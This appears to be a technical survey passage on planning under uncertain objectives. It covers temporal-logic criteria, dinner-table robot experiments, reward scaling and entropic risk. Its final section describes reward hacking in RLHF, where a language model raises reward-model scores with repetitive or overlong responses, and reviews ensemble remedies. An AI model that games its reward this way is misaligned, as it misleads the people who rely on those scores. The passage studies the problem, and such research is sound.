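The chance-constrained criterion uses δ only to choose which formulas the robot considers, whereas the percentile rule for numerical returns looks for a result that holds with probability at least 1−δ. If the robot can satisfy all the chosen formulas in one run, and its actions succeed, it fails with probability at most δ. If the formulas conflict, it satisfies the ones with more weight, and δ does not limit its probability of failure.

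Suppose that formula a has probability 0.3 and formulas b, c and d have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. A run can satisfy b, c and d together, but a conflicts with each of them. With δ = 0.3, the robot considers only a, b and c, whose probabilities total 0.8. It satisfies b and c and has no reason to satisfy d, so it may fail with probability 0.5. Satisfying b, c and d would have kept that probability at 0.3, as the user asked.

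Maximum coverage is minimum regret with equal probabilities, so it shares the splitting problem of the most-likely rule. If the list contains two slightly different versions of a formula, that formula counts twice. This is harmless when each formula is one expert's opinion, which is the case Shah and colleagues had in mind.

### When formulas agree and when they conflict

The choice of criterion affects behaviour only for some posteriors. If the most probable formula is also the strictest, so that any run satisfying it satisfies all the others, the four criteria lead to the same behaviour. If the most probable formula is the loosest, the most-likely criterion requires only that formula, while minimum regret and maximum coverage favour runs that satisfy the strictest, and therefore all the others.

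Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small world with a hazard, T0, and three places to visit, W0, W1 and W2. In one test, each of three possible formulas required the agent to avoid T0 and visit one place: W0 (probability 0.4), W1 (0.25) or W2 (0.35). The agent could satisfy all three formulas by visiting all three places. An agent trained on the most-likely criterion always visited W0 and sometimes the others. Agents trained on minimum regret or maximum coverage visited all three, in every possible order. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained agent dropped the W1 formula and always visited W0 and W2. The two remaining formulas have a total probability of 0.75, so the probability of failure is 0.25, which is within the limit.

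In another test the formulas conflict. Two of them, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, require a visit to one of W0 and W1 and forbid W2. The remaining formula, with 0.8, requires W2. (The paper prints the two less likely formulas identically, which must be a mistake, since the text assigns them different places. The scores are the same whichever is which.)

| Behaviour | Probability that it satisfies the true formula | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret |
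|---|---|---|---|
| Visit W0 and W1, avoid W2 | 0.2 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Visit W2 | 0.8 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | −0.05 − 0.15 + 0.8 = 0.6 |

An agent that maximises coverage therefore satisfies two formulas that are probably wrong, while one that minimises average regret goes to W2. Under the minimax-regret rule from the earlier section, the agent would choose between these two behaviours by tossing a coin, which limits its regret, averaged over the toss, to 1 under every formula.

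With δ = 0.1, the chance-constrained agent considers the formulas with probabilities 0.8 and 0.15. Going to W2 scores 0.65, so the agent goes there and violates the true formula with probability 0.2, twice the limit the user set. No behaviour in this world could have met that limit, so a planner that enforced it would have found no solution, and the user would probably want to know that.

### The parcel example as formulas

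Translating the parcel hypotheses into logic can lose some of their meaning. H1 becomes F *delivered*, and H3 becomes G ¬*patch*, where *patch* is true whenever the robot touches the patch, including its edge. H2, which is to avoid the ground where that is easy, has no exact translation because it is a matter of degree. The nearest formula is F *delivered* ∧ G ¬*inside*, which allows the robot to touch the edge of the patch but not to drive over the squares inside it.

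Crossing the patch (A) and cutting its corner (B) now satisfy only H1, so each succeeds with probability 0.55. The detour (C) satisfies H1 and H2 and succeeds with probability 0.90, while staying put (D) satisfies only H3 and succeeds with probability 0.10. The detour is optimal under minimum regret, maximum coverage and the chance-constrained criterion with δ = 0.10. The most-likely criterion ranks the three routes equally.

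That seems a sensible result, but the robot's scores don't account for how bad each violation is. Brushing the edge and driving straight across count as the same violation of H3, although the table puts them 39 points apart. If H3 had a probability of 0.10, the scores would be the same whether the patch were somebody's garden or a cliff. Signal temporal logic, which also handles measured quantities, has a graded score called robustness. For "always stay clear of the patch", robustness is the shortest distance between the robot and the patch during the run, and it is negative if the robot drives in.

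### One automaton for all the formulas

A planner can treat all four criteria as ordinary planning problems if it adds the right memory to the state. Shah and colleagues build this memory from an automaton, a diagram of states with rules for moving between them. Their example has two formulas, and Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, retell it with tableware:

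- The strict formula, with probability 0.3, is G ¬*fork* ∧ F *bowl* ∧ (¬*bowl* U *plate*). The fork must never go on the table, the bowl must, and the plate must come before the bowl.
- The loose formula, with probability 0.7, is G ¬*fork* ∧ F *bowl*. The order doesn't matter.

(The retelling has a slip: it claims that a run that satisfies the loose formula also satisfies the strict one. The opposite is true.)

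The construction has four steps:

1. After every event, the planner rewrites each formula as the requirement that remains. This is called progression. When the plate arrives, the strict formula loses its clause about order and becomes the same as the loose one. When the bowl arrives, "the bowl must arrive" disappears, and only "no fork" remains. If the fork arrives, both formulas become false.
2. The different versions of a formula are the states of its automaton. The strict formula has four and the loose formula has three.
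3. The planner combines the automata by tracking both formulas at once. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of states, but most of them can't occur. For example, the strict formula can't be satisfied while the loose one is false. Starting from the initial pair and following every possible event, the planner finds only five.
4. It gives a reward to the pairs at which both formulas are settled, using the chosen criterion.

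With minimum regret, the result is:

| What has happened | Strict formula | Loose formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | plate, then bowl, no fork | bowl, no fork | 0 |
| Plate | bowl, no fork | bowl, no fork | 0 |
| Plate, then bowl | satisfied if no fork follows | satisfied if no fork follows | 1.0 |
| Bowl without plate | false | satisfied if no fork follows | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Fork | false | false | −1.0 |

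The best plan is to place the plate, then the bowl, and then stop. A robot that follows only the more likely formula could put the bowl down first, which would be wrong with probability 0.3. Putting the plate down first satisfies both formulas, so uncertainty about the order has no downside here except perhaps a little extra time.

The planner ends the run as soon as both formulas are settled and counts "no fork so far" as a success, so the automaton does not guard against a fork that arrives afterward. This is fine if the robot stops when the table is ready.

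The method accepts only formulas that combine requirements a finite run can violate, such as "never place the fork", with requirements a finite run can satisfy, such as "eventually place the bowl". It cannot handle a requirement to keep returning to the charging station forever, because no finite run can show whether that requirement is met or violated. For general LTL, planners need automata that read infinite runs. According to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), the size of these automata can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula when actions have uncertain outcomes.

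To plan, the robot pairs each state of the world with each state of the automaton. On this enlarged state space, the reward depends only on the current state, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm works. The averaging shortcut from the expected-value rule also applies here. The formulas require different memory, but once the state contains all of it, a single reward function can replace the whole posterior.

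The enlarged state space can be huge, because in the worst case the combined automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas. However, the robot can use a single observed step to update its value estimates for every automaton state. This works because placing a bowl has the same effect on the table in every automaton state, and the automaton specifies how each of its states changes when the bowl is placed. In the dinner-table task, agents trained this way learned faster, and their results varied less between training runs.

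### The dinner table

Shah and colleagues used the posterior that the earlier inference method had produced from 30 of the demonstrations, because it was the most uncertain one available. It contained 25 formulas, which were on average 85% similar to the true one, measured by shared clauses. The true formula was the fourth most likely of the 25, so its probability was at most 0.25.

The robot chose which of the eight pieces to place next, and each attempt succeeded 80% of the time in the training simulation. The table has 2⁸ = 256 states, one for each combination of placed pieces. The automaton for all 25 formulas has 3,025 states, so combining the two gives 774,400 states. The eight pieces can be placed in 40,320 orders, of which 6,720 respect the true order of the large plate, small plate and bowl.

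After training, they ran each policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation. They did not test maximum coverage on this task.

| Criterion | Formulas considered | Automaton states | Robot runs without a violation | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Distinct orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 20 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 20 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
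| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 12 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

In the experiment's clearest result, the robot that followed the most likely formula broke the true requirement about half the time, because that formula lacked one of the required orders. The most-likely rule is prone to this sort of failure because it ignores the other 24 formulas, even when the one it picks is missing a clause.

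The other three criteria differ little. Shah and colleagues describe a trade-off in which minimum regret is the most risk-averse criterion and also the least creative, since it produces the fewest distinct orders. The loss of variety is clear, because a robot that tries to satisfy 25 formulas also obeys their extra ordering constraints and has fewer ways to set the table. The later paper by Shah and colleagues calls this over-constraining a drawback of planning for the whole posterior, and has the robot show doubtful runs to the teacher to narrow the posterior down. The difference in risk is less certain, because 3 violations against 5 in 20,000 runs could easily be chance, and the policies act partly at random anyway. On the robot arm the three criteria did equally well, and 20 runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

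Here too, "risk-averse" describes the resulting behavior, not the minimum regret criterion itself. The criterion led to cautious behavior in the table task because a robot could satisfy almost all of the formulas together. In the world with W0, W1 and W2, it allowed a 0.2 probability of failure.

### Why dropping the true formula did little harm

With δ = 0.3, the robot considered three formulas. The true formula ranked fourth, so the robot must have planned without it. Even so, the robot violated the true formula in only 13 of 20,000 runs.

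Shah and colleagues don't discuss this, but the structure of the formulas suggests an explanation. Each formula is a list of clauses, and a run that satisfies several formulas satisfies all of their clauses. If one formula requires the large plate before the small plate, and another requires the small plate before the bowl, a robot that satisfies both puts the three pieces down in the correct order, even though neither formula is the true one. If none of the three formulas had contained the order that was missing from the most likely one, the robot would probably have violated that order often, as it did when it followed the most likely formula alone.

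If this explanation is right, δ = 0.3 works only when the formulas the robot considers are compatible and together contain every clause of the true formula. Both conditions are likely to hold when all the candidates are lists of clauses from the same demonstrations, but neither is guaranteed when the candidates are different people's opinions or different readings of an ambiguous sentence. If δ were large enough to leave only the most likely formula, violations would again occur in one run in two.

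The result does give some support to planning for many formulas at once, though. The posterior gave most of its probability to wrong formulas, but the robot still behaved correctly because they were wrong in different ways.

### Sentences with several readings

A single command can also translate into several formulas. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, start from the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which has two readings. In the narrow reading, the robot has to avoid A only if it goes to C, while in the wide reading it has to avoid A whether it goes to B or C.

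The system keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses of a sentence and converts each into a formula with fixed templates. It then merges equivalent formulas and adds their scores, so a formula's probability isn't split when the parser finds it in several ways. For this command, the narrow reading gets 0.68 and the wide one 0.32. On 12 test sentences, five of them ambiguous, the system found every reading the researchers had identified by hand. ChatGPT, with a single prompt, found 11 of the 14 readings of the ambiguous sentences.

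They leave planning with the resulting list to future work, but the four criteria apply to it directly. A robot that follows the most likely reading may drive through A on its way to B. This violates the wide reading, so the robot fails with probability 0.32. A robot that avoids A satisfies both readings, because the wide reading is stricter. Minimum regret and maximum coverage therefore keep the robot out of A if there is another way to B or C. The chance-constrained criterion does the same if δ is below about 0.32. Above that, it no longer requires the robot to satisfy the wide reading.

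The hardest sentence in the test tells the robot to reach B within 10 seconds, and then C within 15 seconds or D within 5, "while avoiding A". It has five readings, and the top two have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, so the most-likely criterion chooses between them on a difference of 0.02. A robot that reaches B and then C in time, and stays out of A for the full 25 seconds, satisfies all five. Disagreements about how far "while avoiding A" extends seem to be harmless in this way, because a careful robot can satisfy every reading. However, avoiding A throughout may require a longer route, and is impossible if the only way to B leads through A.

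The probabilities are less reliable than the list of readings because they come from the parser's scores, which reflect how English sentences are usually put together, not how much this speaker minds the robot driving through A. With minimum regret, errors in the probabilities matter only when the readings conflict.

### Where recent planners put the uncertainty

Work on temporal logic planning since 2025 has mostly treated the formula as known and something else as uncertain. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025), the robot knows that it must go to region 1 and then to region 2, but has only probabilities for where the regions are. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) fixes the formula and treats the outcomes of actions as uncertain, some with known probabilities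 and some without. The 2026 survey of temporal logic in robotics defines its three main planning problems for a single given formula, and its chapter on uncertainty covers noisy perception, outside disturbances and physical contact.

*Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to handling an uncertain formula because its planner keeps a probability for each automaton state, but these probabilities reflect uncertain perception. For example, a robot may know that the plate must come before the bowl but be unable to see whether the plate is there, so it doesn't know which part of the requirement it has already met. Uncertainty about the formula could be represented in the same way, by putting the automata for all the formulas side by side and letting the robot be unsure which one it started in. Maximising the probability of success would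 then be the same as the minimum-regret criterion. The published planner would need to be extended to do this, because it starts from a single known automaton state.

Methods that learn formulas often discard the uncertainty before planning starts. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) allows for errors in the recorded demonstrations by requiring the learned formula to fit only one run close to each recording. It produces one short formula, which gives a planner no information about whether another formula fitted nearly as well. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) reviews Bayesian methods that keep more of the uncertainty. A method from 2024 infers reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, from expert behaviour, but it has no guarantee of converging to the right one with more data.

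The most closely related recent paper is *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), in which a robot in an unknown building gets a vague instruction and isn't told which outcomes count as success. The robot keeps a joint belief about the state of the building and the set of successful end states, and updates it while exploring. Unlike the robot at the dinner table, it can learn about its objective while it acts. But a set of end states, like a reward for the finished table, can't express that the plate has to be placed before the bowl unless the state itself records what happened earlier.

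## How the zero point and scale of each objective change the choice

A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, so the robot at the dinner table could score every formula with the same two numbers. Returns have no common zero point or scale, yet most decision rules compare them directly across hypotheses. How much this matters depends on the rule.

### What human behaviour leaves open

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change an agent's optimal behaviour in any environment. The constant is like income that the agent gets whatever it does, and the multiplier is like the choice between dollars and cents. So an observer who sees only optimal behaviour can't determine either.

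Knowing how a person ranks all gambles over trajectories would not determine the zero point or scale of their objective. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, adding any constant to the returns, or multiplying them by any positive number, leaves that ranking unchanged.

Noisy choices reveal more, because how often a person makes mistakes depends on the scale of the returns. In the first section, a person for whom H1 is true chose the corner over the detour with probability 0.95, because the returns differ by 3 and β is 1. If the returns were three times as large, the probability would be 0.9999. The same paper proves that enough such choices would determine the scale exactly. But the robot has to know β, because returns a third as large with β = 3 would also give 0.95. If it assumes the same β for everyone, it will conclude that a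 careless person hardly minds what the robot does. The paper also warns that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the scale at all.

A constant added to the reward at every step can change the best behaviour if some runs are longer than others. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes this point about tasks that end on success or failure. Suppose crossing the patch takes 4 steps and the detour takes 10. An extra point per step raises the return for crossing under H1 from 10 to 14, and the return for the detour from 5 to 15, so the robot prefers the longer route. Comparisons between stretches of equal length can't reveal the extra point, because it adds the same amount to both. Amin and Singh's result doesn't apply here, because their agents never stop. The examples below add the constant to the whole return, so it is the same for every route.

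### Moving the zero and changing the scale

The worst-case robot stays put (D) because that option has a return of 0 under every hypothesis in the parcel table. Suppose the engineer measures returns from the detour instead, while the person's wishes stay the same. The detour then scores 0 under every hypothesis, and staying put scores −5, −5 and 1. The lowest returns become −39 for crossing, −9 for the corner, 0 for the detour and −5 for staying put, so the robot takes the detour (C).

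Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why in their appendix. If an engineer sets the features of one action to zero, that action returns 0 under every sampled weight vector. The planner compares the lowest return of each action, so it picks the action at zero unless another action returns more than 0 under every vector. In the parcel table, no action is better than another under all three hypotheses, so the worst-case robot takes whichever action the engineer measures from, even crossing the patch. Better inference wouldn't help, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that their posterior stays the same when all the features shift by a fixed amount.

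Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis doesn't change which action the expected-value rule picks, because it changes every action's score by the same amount. Rescaling those returns can change the choice. If the returns under H3 are tripled, cutting the corner (B) scores 3.5 and the detour scores 4.2, so the robot switches to the detour. The switch happens once the multiplier passes about 2.2. The regret rule also depends on scale but not on added constants, which cancel when it subtracts two returns under the same hypothesis.

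The next table shows what happens when somebody changes the returns under one hypothesis only.

| Rule | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | never matters | never matters |
| Expected value | never matters | H3 × 3: B becomes C |
| Regret | never matters | H1 × 3: C becomes B |
| Worst case | H3 + 2: D becomes C | H3 × 3, after adding 12 to H3: C becomes B |
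| Tail average, worst 20% | H3 + 20: C becomes B | H3 × 6: C becomes D |
| Percentile, δ = 0.10 | H1 − 5: B becomes A | H2 × 3: B becomes A |

Multiplying a column of the original table can't change the worst-case rule's choice, because staying put still returns 0 and every other action still has a negative return under H3. Changing that choice requires the extra 12. Making the same change to all three hypotheses doesn't alter any rule's choice.

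### Three reference points for the cautious planner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards are relative and need a reference point. They tried three reference points, and for each one they subtracted a number from the returns under each sampled weight vector wᵢ.

The first reference point is the initial state, whose features they set to zero. When the sampled weights give very different values for everything else, the robot stays where it is, or tries to. The parcel table uses this reference point.

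The second reference point is the average features φ̃ that the robot would have collected in training by following the designer's proxy. An unsure robot then tries to repeat what it would have done in training. This makes no difference in the parcel example, because a delivery over ordinary ground has the same return under H1, H2 and H3, so all the columns shift equally. The two reference points lead to different choices when the hypotheses disagree about familiar things. Suppose the robot has an ordinary route and one sampled weight vector makes deliveries slightly undesirable. A robot that measures from the initial state would stay at home, but one that measures from training would make the delivery, because an ordinary delivery now scores 0 under every hypothesis and staying at home scores below 0 under most of them.

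The third is the logarithm of the normalising constant in the maximum-entropy model:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ

Subtracting cᵢ from a trajectory's return gives the log probability that a noisily rational person with weights wᵢ would choose that trajectory. If the robot maximises the lowest of these scores, it chooses behaviour that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every hypothesis. For the four parcel actions, the cᵢ are 10.1, 6.4 and 0.3, a little above the best returns of 10, 6 and 0. The lowest scores are −40.3 for crossing, −10.3 for the corner, −5.1 for the detour and −10.1 for staying put. With the sign reversed, these are close to the largest regrets of 40, 10, 5 and 10, so this version of the worst-case rule behaves much like the regret rule, and the robot takes the detour. The two rules are less alike when there are many good trajectories, because each one raises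 cᵢ further above the best return.

In a preliminary comparison in Lavaland, using the training features as the reference point worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a path similar to one from training despite the lava. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. A robot on a map of entirely new terrain would have no such path, and measuring from the training features would give it little guidance.

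Brown and colleagues subtract the demonstrator's return, which is also a reference point. This treats the demonstrator's behaviour as an acceptable default under every hypothesis, even if the demonstrator never noticed the patch.

### Ways to fix the scale

A reference point does not fix the scale, because tripling the returns under H3 also triples the differences between them. The scale therefore needs a separate convention. The following table applies several scale conventions to the parcel example, using the expected-value rule.

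| Convention | Choice | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery score has weight 1 (the parcel table) | B | The person wants the parcel equally under every hypothesis |
| Every weight vector has length 1 | A | The person's preferences have the same total strength under every hypothesis |
| The best and worst actions are 1 point apart | B | The same amount is at stake under every hypothesis |
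| The returns of the four actions have standard deviation 1 | B | The actions differ equally, on the whole, under every hypothesis |
| Each objective is satisfied or not | C | All objectives matter equally, and so do all violations of one objective |

Rescaling the weights to length 1 leads the robot to cross the patch. The weights under H3, (1, −16, −1), have a length of about 16, so rescaling divides every return under H3 by about 16. The parcel then counts for only about a sixteenth as much if the person hates tyre tracks. Keeping the delivery weight at 1 seems more reasonable here, since the person asked for the parcel whatever they think of the ground.

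It is not always clear which values the hypotheses should be scaled to agree on. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Total utilitarianism judges a population by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. If the two theories are scaled to agree on the value of worlds with one person, the sum is so much larger than the average in a world of billions that someone who thinks average utilitarianism much more likely should still almost always follow the total view. If they are scaled to agree on worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view determines almost every real decision.

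The article therefore considers scaling each theory by a statistic such as its range or variance, so that equally likely theories have equal influence. Amin and Singh also use a range from 0 to 1, but only to recognise when two reward functions are versions of the same one. Using this range to compare different reward functions requires the assumption in the table.

Scaling the returns separately for each decision can be dangerous. Driving through the patch at full speed returns 20, 4 and −100 under H1, H2 and H3. Its expected return is 2.4, against 5.5 for the corner, so a robot that uses the original returns rejects it. If each column is scaled to a range of 1, full speed scores 0.68 and the corner 0.56. Scaling by the standard deviation also favours full speed. The return of −100 widens the range under H3, so each point of harm counts for less. With a range of 1, a hypothesis with probability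 0.10 can change the difference between two actions' expected scores by at most 0.10, however severe the harm under that hypothesis.

The article recommends scaling over all the decisions an agent might face, because some decisions have higher stakes under one theory than under another. It also proves that scaling each decision separately can lead to circular choices. When there are two options, separate scaling gives every theory the same stake, so the decision becomes a majority vote weighted by each theory's probability, and such majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The drawback of scaling over all decisions is that the agent needs to know how likely it is to face each one and what value every theory assigns to its options.

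In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tried this idea with trained agents, giving each moral theory its own reward function and probability. They warn that under the expected-value rule a theory measured in "micro-utils" would get far too much weight next to one measured in "utils". One of their methods divides each theory's action values by their standard deviation, using the average variance over the states the agent visits. Another assigns each theory votes for or against actions, up to the same limit for every theory, and multiplies the votes by the theory's probability. Voting doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but raising the stakes for one theory may not give it more influence. Voting can also fail to choose a compromise that no theory ranks first, which would rule out the detour in the parcel example.

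People also disagree about which statistic to use. The philosophy article argues for the variance, because the range gives too much influence to theories that sort everything into two levels. In its example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory with limits on how good or bad the world can be, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids lying. Scaling by the range makes one lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she must not lie to a murderer to save her family. By contrast, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, finds that the range is the only one of five statistics that meets all four conditions it checks. One condition concerns copies of an option. Listing the detour twice, as a left-hand and a right-hand version, changes the variance but not the range.

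Sophie's problem also affects objectives that are either satisfied or not. If every hypothesis is a formula, each has two levels and none has an advantage over the others. But suppose only H3 is a formula, and the returns under H1 and H2 are scaled over every job the robot might do. Touching the edge of the patch would then change the value under H3 by its full range, while a failed delivery would change the value under H1 by only a small part of its range.

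A reference policy can set both the zero and the scale. Liu and colleagues assume that all the candidate reward functions have the same mean and standard deviation over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They set these to 0 and 1, and correctly point out that other values would lead to the same policy, but the result does depend on the candidates sharing them. If the reference policy never goes near the patch, H1, H2 and H3 have the same mean and standard deviation over the states and actions it visits. The convention then leaves the parcel returns in the same proportions as in the table, and can't be used to test whether a person who minds the patch would mind by 40 points.

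The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which Liu and colleagues build on, bounds the improvement over a base policy divided by the standard deviation of the true reward, so shifting or rescaling the true reward doesn't affect it. But nobody knows that standard deviation, so a guaranteed improvement of half a standard deviation could be important to the person or hardly noticeable.

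## When the posterior over objectives is wrong

All the decision rules take the list of hypotheses as given, and most also use their probabilities. The true objective may be missing from the list, the probabilities may be overconfident, or a robot that samples its hypotheses may miss a rare one that matters. Cautious rules, which researchers often recommend as protection against such errors, evaluate plans only under the listed hypotheses. If the true objective is missing, a cautious rule helps the robot avoid a harmful plan only if that plan also scores badly under some listed hypothesis.

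### The true objective is missing

Suppose driving over the middle of the patch would damage a power cable buried just beneath it. None of the parcel hypotheses includes a cable, but H3 penalizes driving over the patch for a different reason, so a robot that takes the detour (C) because of H3 also avoids damaging the cable.

Suppose instead that somebody is asleep behind a window on the detour, and that the person minds noise there more than anything else. Under this objective the detour returns −30, and the other actions return the same as under H1. The regret rule and the tail average over the worst 20% both send the robot on the detour. The expected-value rule cuts the corner (B) and earns 8, and the most-likely rule crosses the patch (A) and earns 10. The two cautious rules that take the detour do worse because the patch is the only danger the posterior includes. The worst-case rule keeps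 the robot where it is (D), which avoids the noise. This works only if doing nothing is harmless, which it would not be if the parcel contained urgent medicine.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when terrain is recorded as colour values, the list of candidate rewards probably contains nothing close to the true reward. Their robot could avoid lava because it received 50 numbers for each square, which allowed weightings that gave lava a very low reward.

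Each hypothesis scores a square by a weighted sum of its red, green and blue values, so it has only three weights. Suppose that the target is yellow, the dirt is reddish brown, and the lava is an orange exactly halfway between them. The score for lava is then always the average of the scores for the target and the dirt. If those are 1 and 0.1, lava scores 0.55. A weighting can give lava −10 only if it gives −10 or less to the target or the dirt, which Alice's reward function makes very improbable. Every plausible hypothesis therefore scores lava above dirt, and all the decision rules send the robot across the lava when that is shorter. More evidence of the same type would only concentrate the probability on whichever wrong hypothesis fits best.

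### The probabilities are too confident

In the first section, a person's choice of the corner over the detour reduced the probability of H3 from 0.10 to about 1 in 63,000. That calculation assumes that people make mistakes less often when more is at stake. If instead the person isn't paying attention one time in ten and picks at random, the same choice leaves H3 with a probability of about 1 in 150, more than 400 times higher.

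The worst-case and regret rules don't use probabilities, so this error doesn't affect them as long as H3 stays on the list. The tail average over the worst 20% allows for probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to five, but not by a factor of 400. Planning for the worst 10% did help Bajgar and colleagues' learner when its posterior was overconfident.

Treating correlated evidence as independent also produces overconfidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer assumes independent errors, and they want to allow for systematic ones. If Alice writes ten reward functions for ten environments and overlooks the same thing each time, a robot that treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be too sure of the objective it infers.

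### Entropic risk

Instead of limiting how far an opponent can change the probabilities, one can charge the opponent for changing them. Let p be the posterior, r the uncertain return of an action and Q the probabilities that the opponent chooses. The action's score is

min over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p)

KL(Q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q/p) under Q. It is 0 when Q equals p and infinite when Q gives any probability to something that p rules out. The number β sets the price (it has nothing to do with the β that measures how rational a person is). The minimum has a simple formula:

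1. Let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q* = p·exp(−r/β)/C. This is the posterior with more weight on low returns.
2. For any Q, log(Q/Q*) = log(Q/p) + r/β + log C.
3. Averaging under Q and multiplying by β gives β·KL(Q‖Q*) = β·KL(Q‖p) + E_Q[r] + β·log C.
4. The opponent's total is therefore −β·log C + β·KL(Q‖Q*). A divergence is never negative, so the total is lowest when Q = Q*.

The score is then

−β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

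which is called the entropic risk measure. As β grows, changing the probabilities becomes too expensive and the score approaches the average return. As β approaches 0, changes become free and the score approaches the lowest return. The parcel robot cuts the corner when β is above about 15, takes the detour when β is between about 0.43 and 15, and stays put below that. At β = 10, the opponent raises the probability of H3 from 0.10 to 0.93 for crossing the patch, but only to 0.17 for the detour, where H3 does less damage.

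The derivation also shows that if the correct probabilities are Q instead of p, the expected return is at least the score minus β·KL(Q‖p). In the example of the inattentive person, the divergence is about 0.034, so at β = 10 the guaranteed return is only 0.34 points below the score. If the true objective is missing from the list, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

When the return is bell-shaped with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the score becomes

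μ − σ²/(2β)

The parcel returns are not bell-shaped, so this formula can give scores that are too high or too low. At β = 10, it scores crossing the patch at −7.7, while the exact score is −17.7. At β = 0.2, it scores the detour at −3.7, although the detour returns at least −1 under every hypothesis.

### The sample misses a rare hypothesis

Suppose a robot draws ten hypotheses from the parcel posterior. The entropic score for crossing the patch at β = 10 is about −18 if H3 is drawn once and about 7 if it isn't drawn. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sampled score is too optimistic on average for any finite sample, because the logarithm is concave.

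No rule can account for a hypothesis that is missing from the sample. The worst-case rule changes most abruptly when such a hypothesis is drawn. Taking the minimum at each step helps only if every danger appears in at least one draw. Rules that use probabilities become accurate as the sample grows, but it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including a hypothesis with probability 0.001. An engineer who already suspects H3 can add it to the list with its probability instead of waiting for it to be drawn.

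### Learned rewards in language-model training

Language models provide the largest body of evidence on errors in learned objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The training objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

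Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and the second term penalises the model π for moving away from a reference model π_ref. Reward hacking means that the scores rise but the responses don't improve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives repetitive and overly long responses as examples. It describes reward hacking as a problem of deciding with a misspecified model. In its general form of the cautious remedy, r is replaced with r − λ·s, where s measures how unreliable the score is.

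In 2023, researchers began to train several reward models for this purpose and treat them as a small sample of hypotheses. As Hahami and colleagues recount, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions around the same time, but found that the models could share errors and that the lowest score could do worse than the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists other ways to allow for uncertain rewards, including lower confidence bounds and Bayesian dropout, a 2016 technique that estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network.

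Hahami and colleagues show that entropic risk connects the three rules. It approaches the average as β grows large and the lowest score as β approaches zero, and it equals the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) when the scores are normally distributed. They conclude that the average is enough when the penalty for leaving the reference model is heavy, and that the lowest score suits a reward model that could be arbitrarily wrong.

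They also suggest using the β from the training objective to set λ, so that λ is no longer a free setting. But one β controls how far the model may move from its reference, and the other controls how much the trainer distrusts the reward. They acknowledge that the two βs need not be equal and set them equal for simplicity, so this default does not follow from the theory.

A Bayesian derivation in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averages this over the posterior. The score is then β·log E[exp(r/β)]. If the posterior over r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so an uncertain response gets a bonus. The expected-value rule would give μ, because the training objective is linear in r. The bonus appears because the derivation averages exp(r/β) instead of r.

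The paper contains no experiments, and its formula needs a good estimate of the variance. With five reward models, the typical error in that estimate is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the further corrections are even harder to estimate. They add that the usual way of training reward models discards information about confidence, since a preference shared by 51% of people gets the same label as one shared by 99%.

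### Errors that all the reward models share

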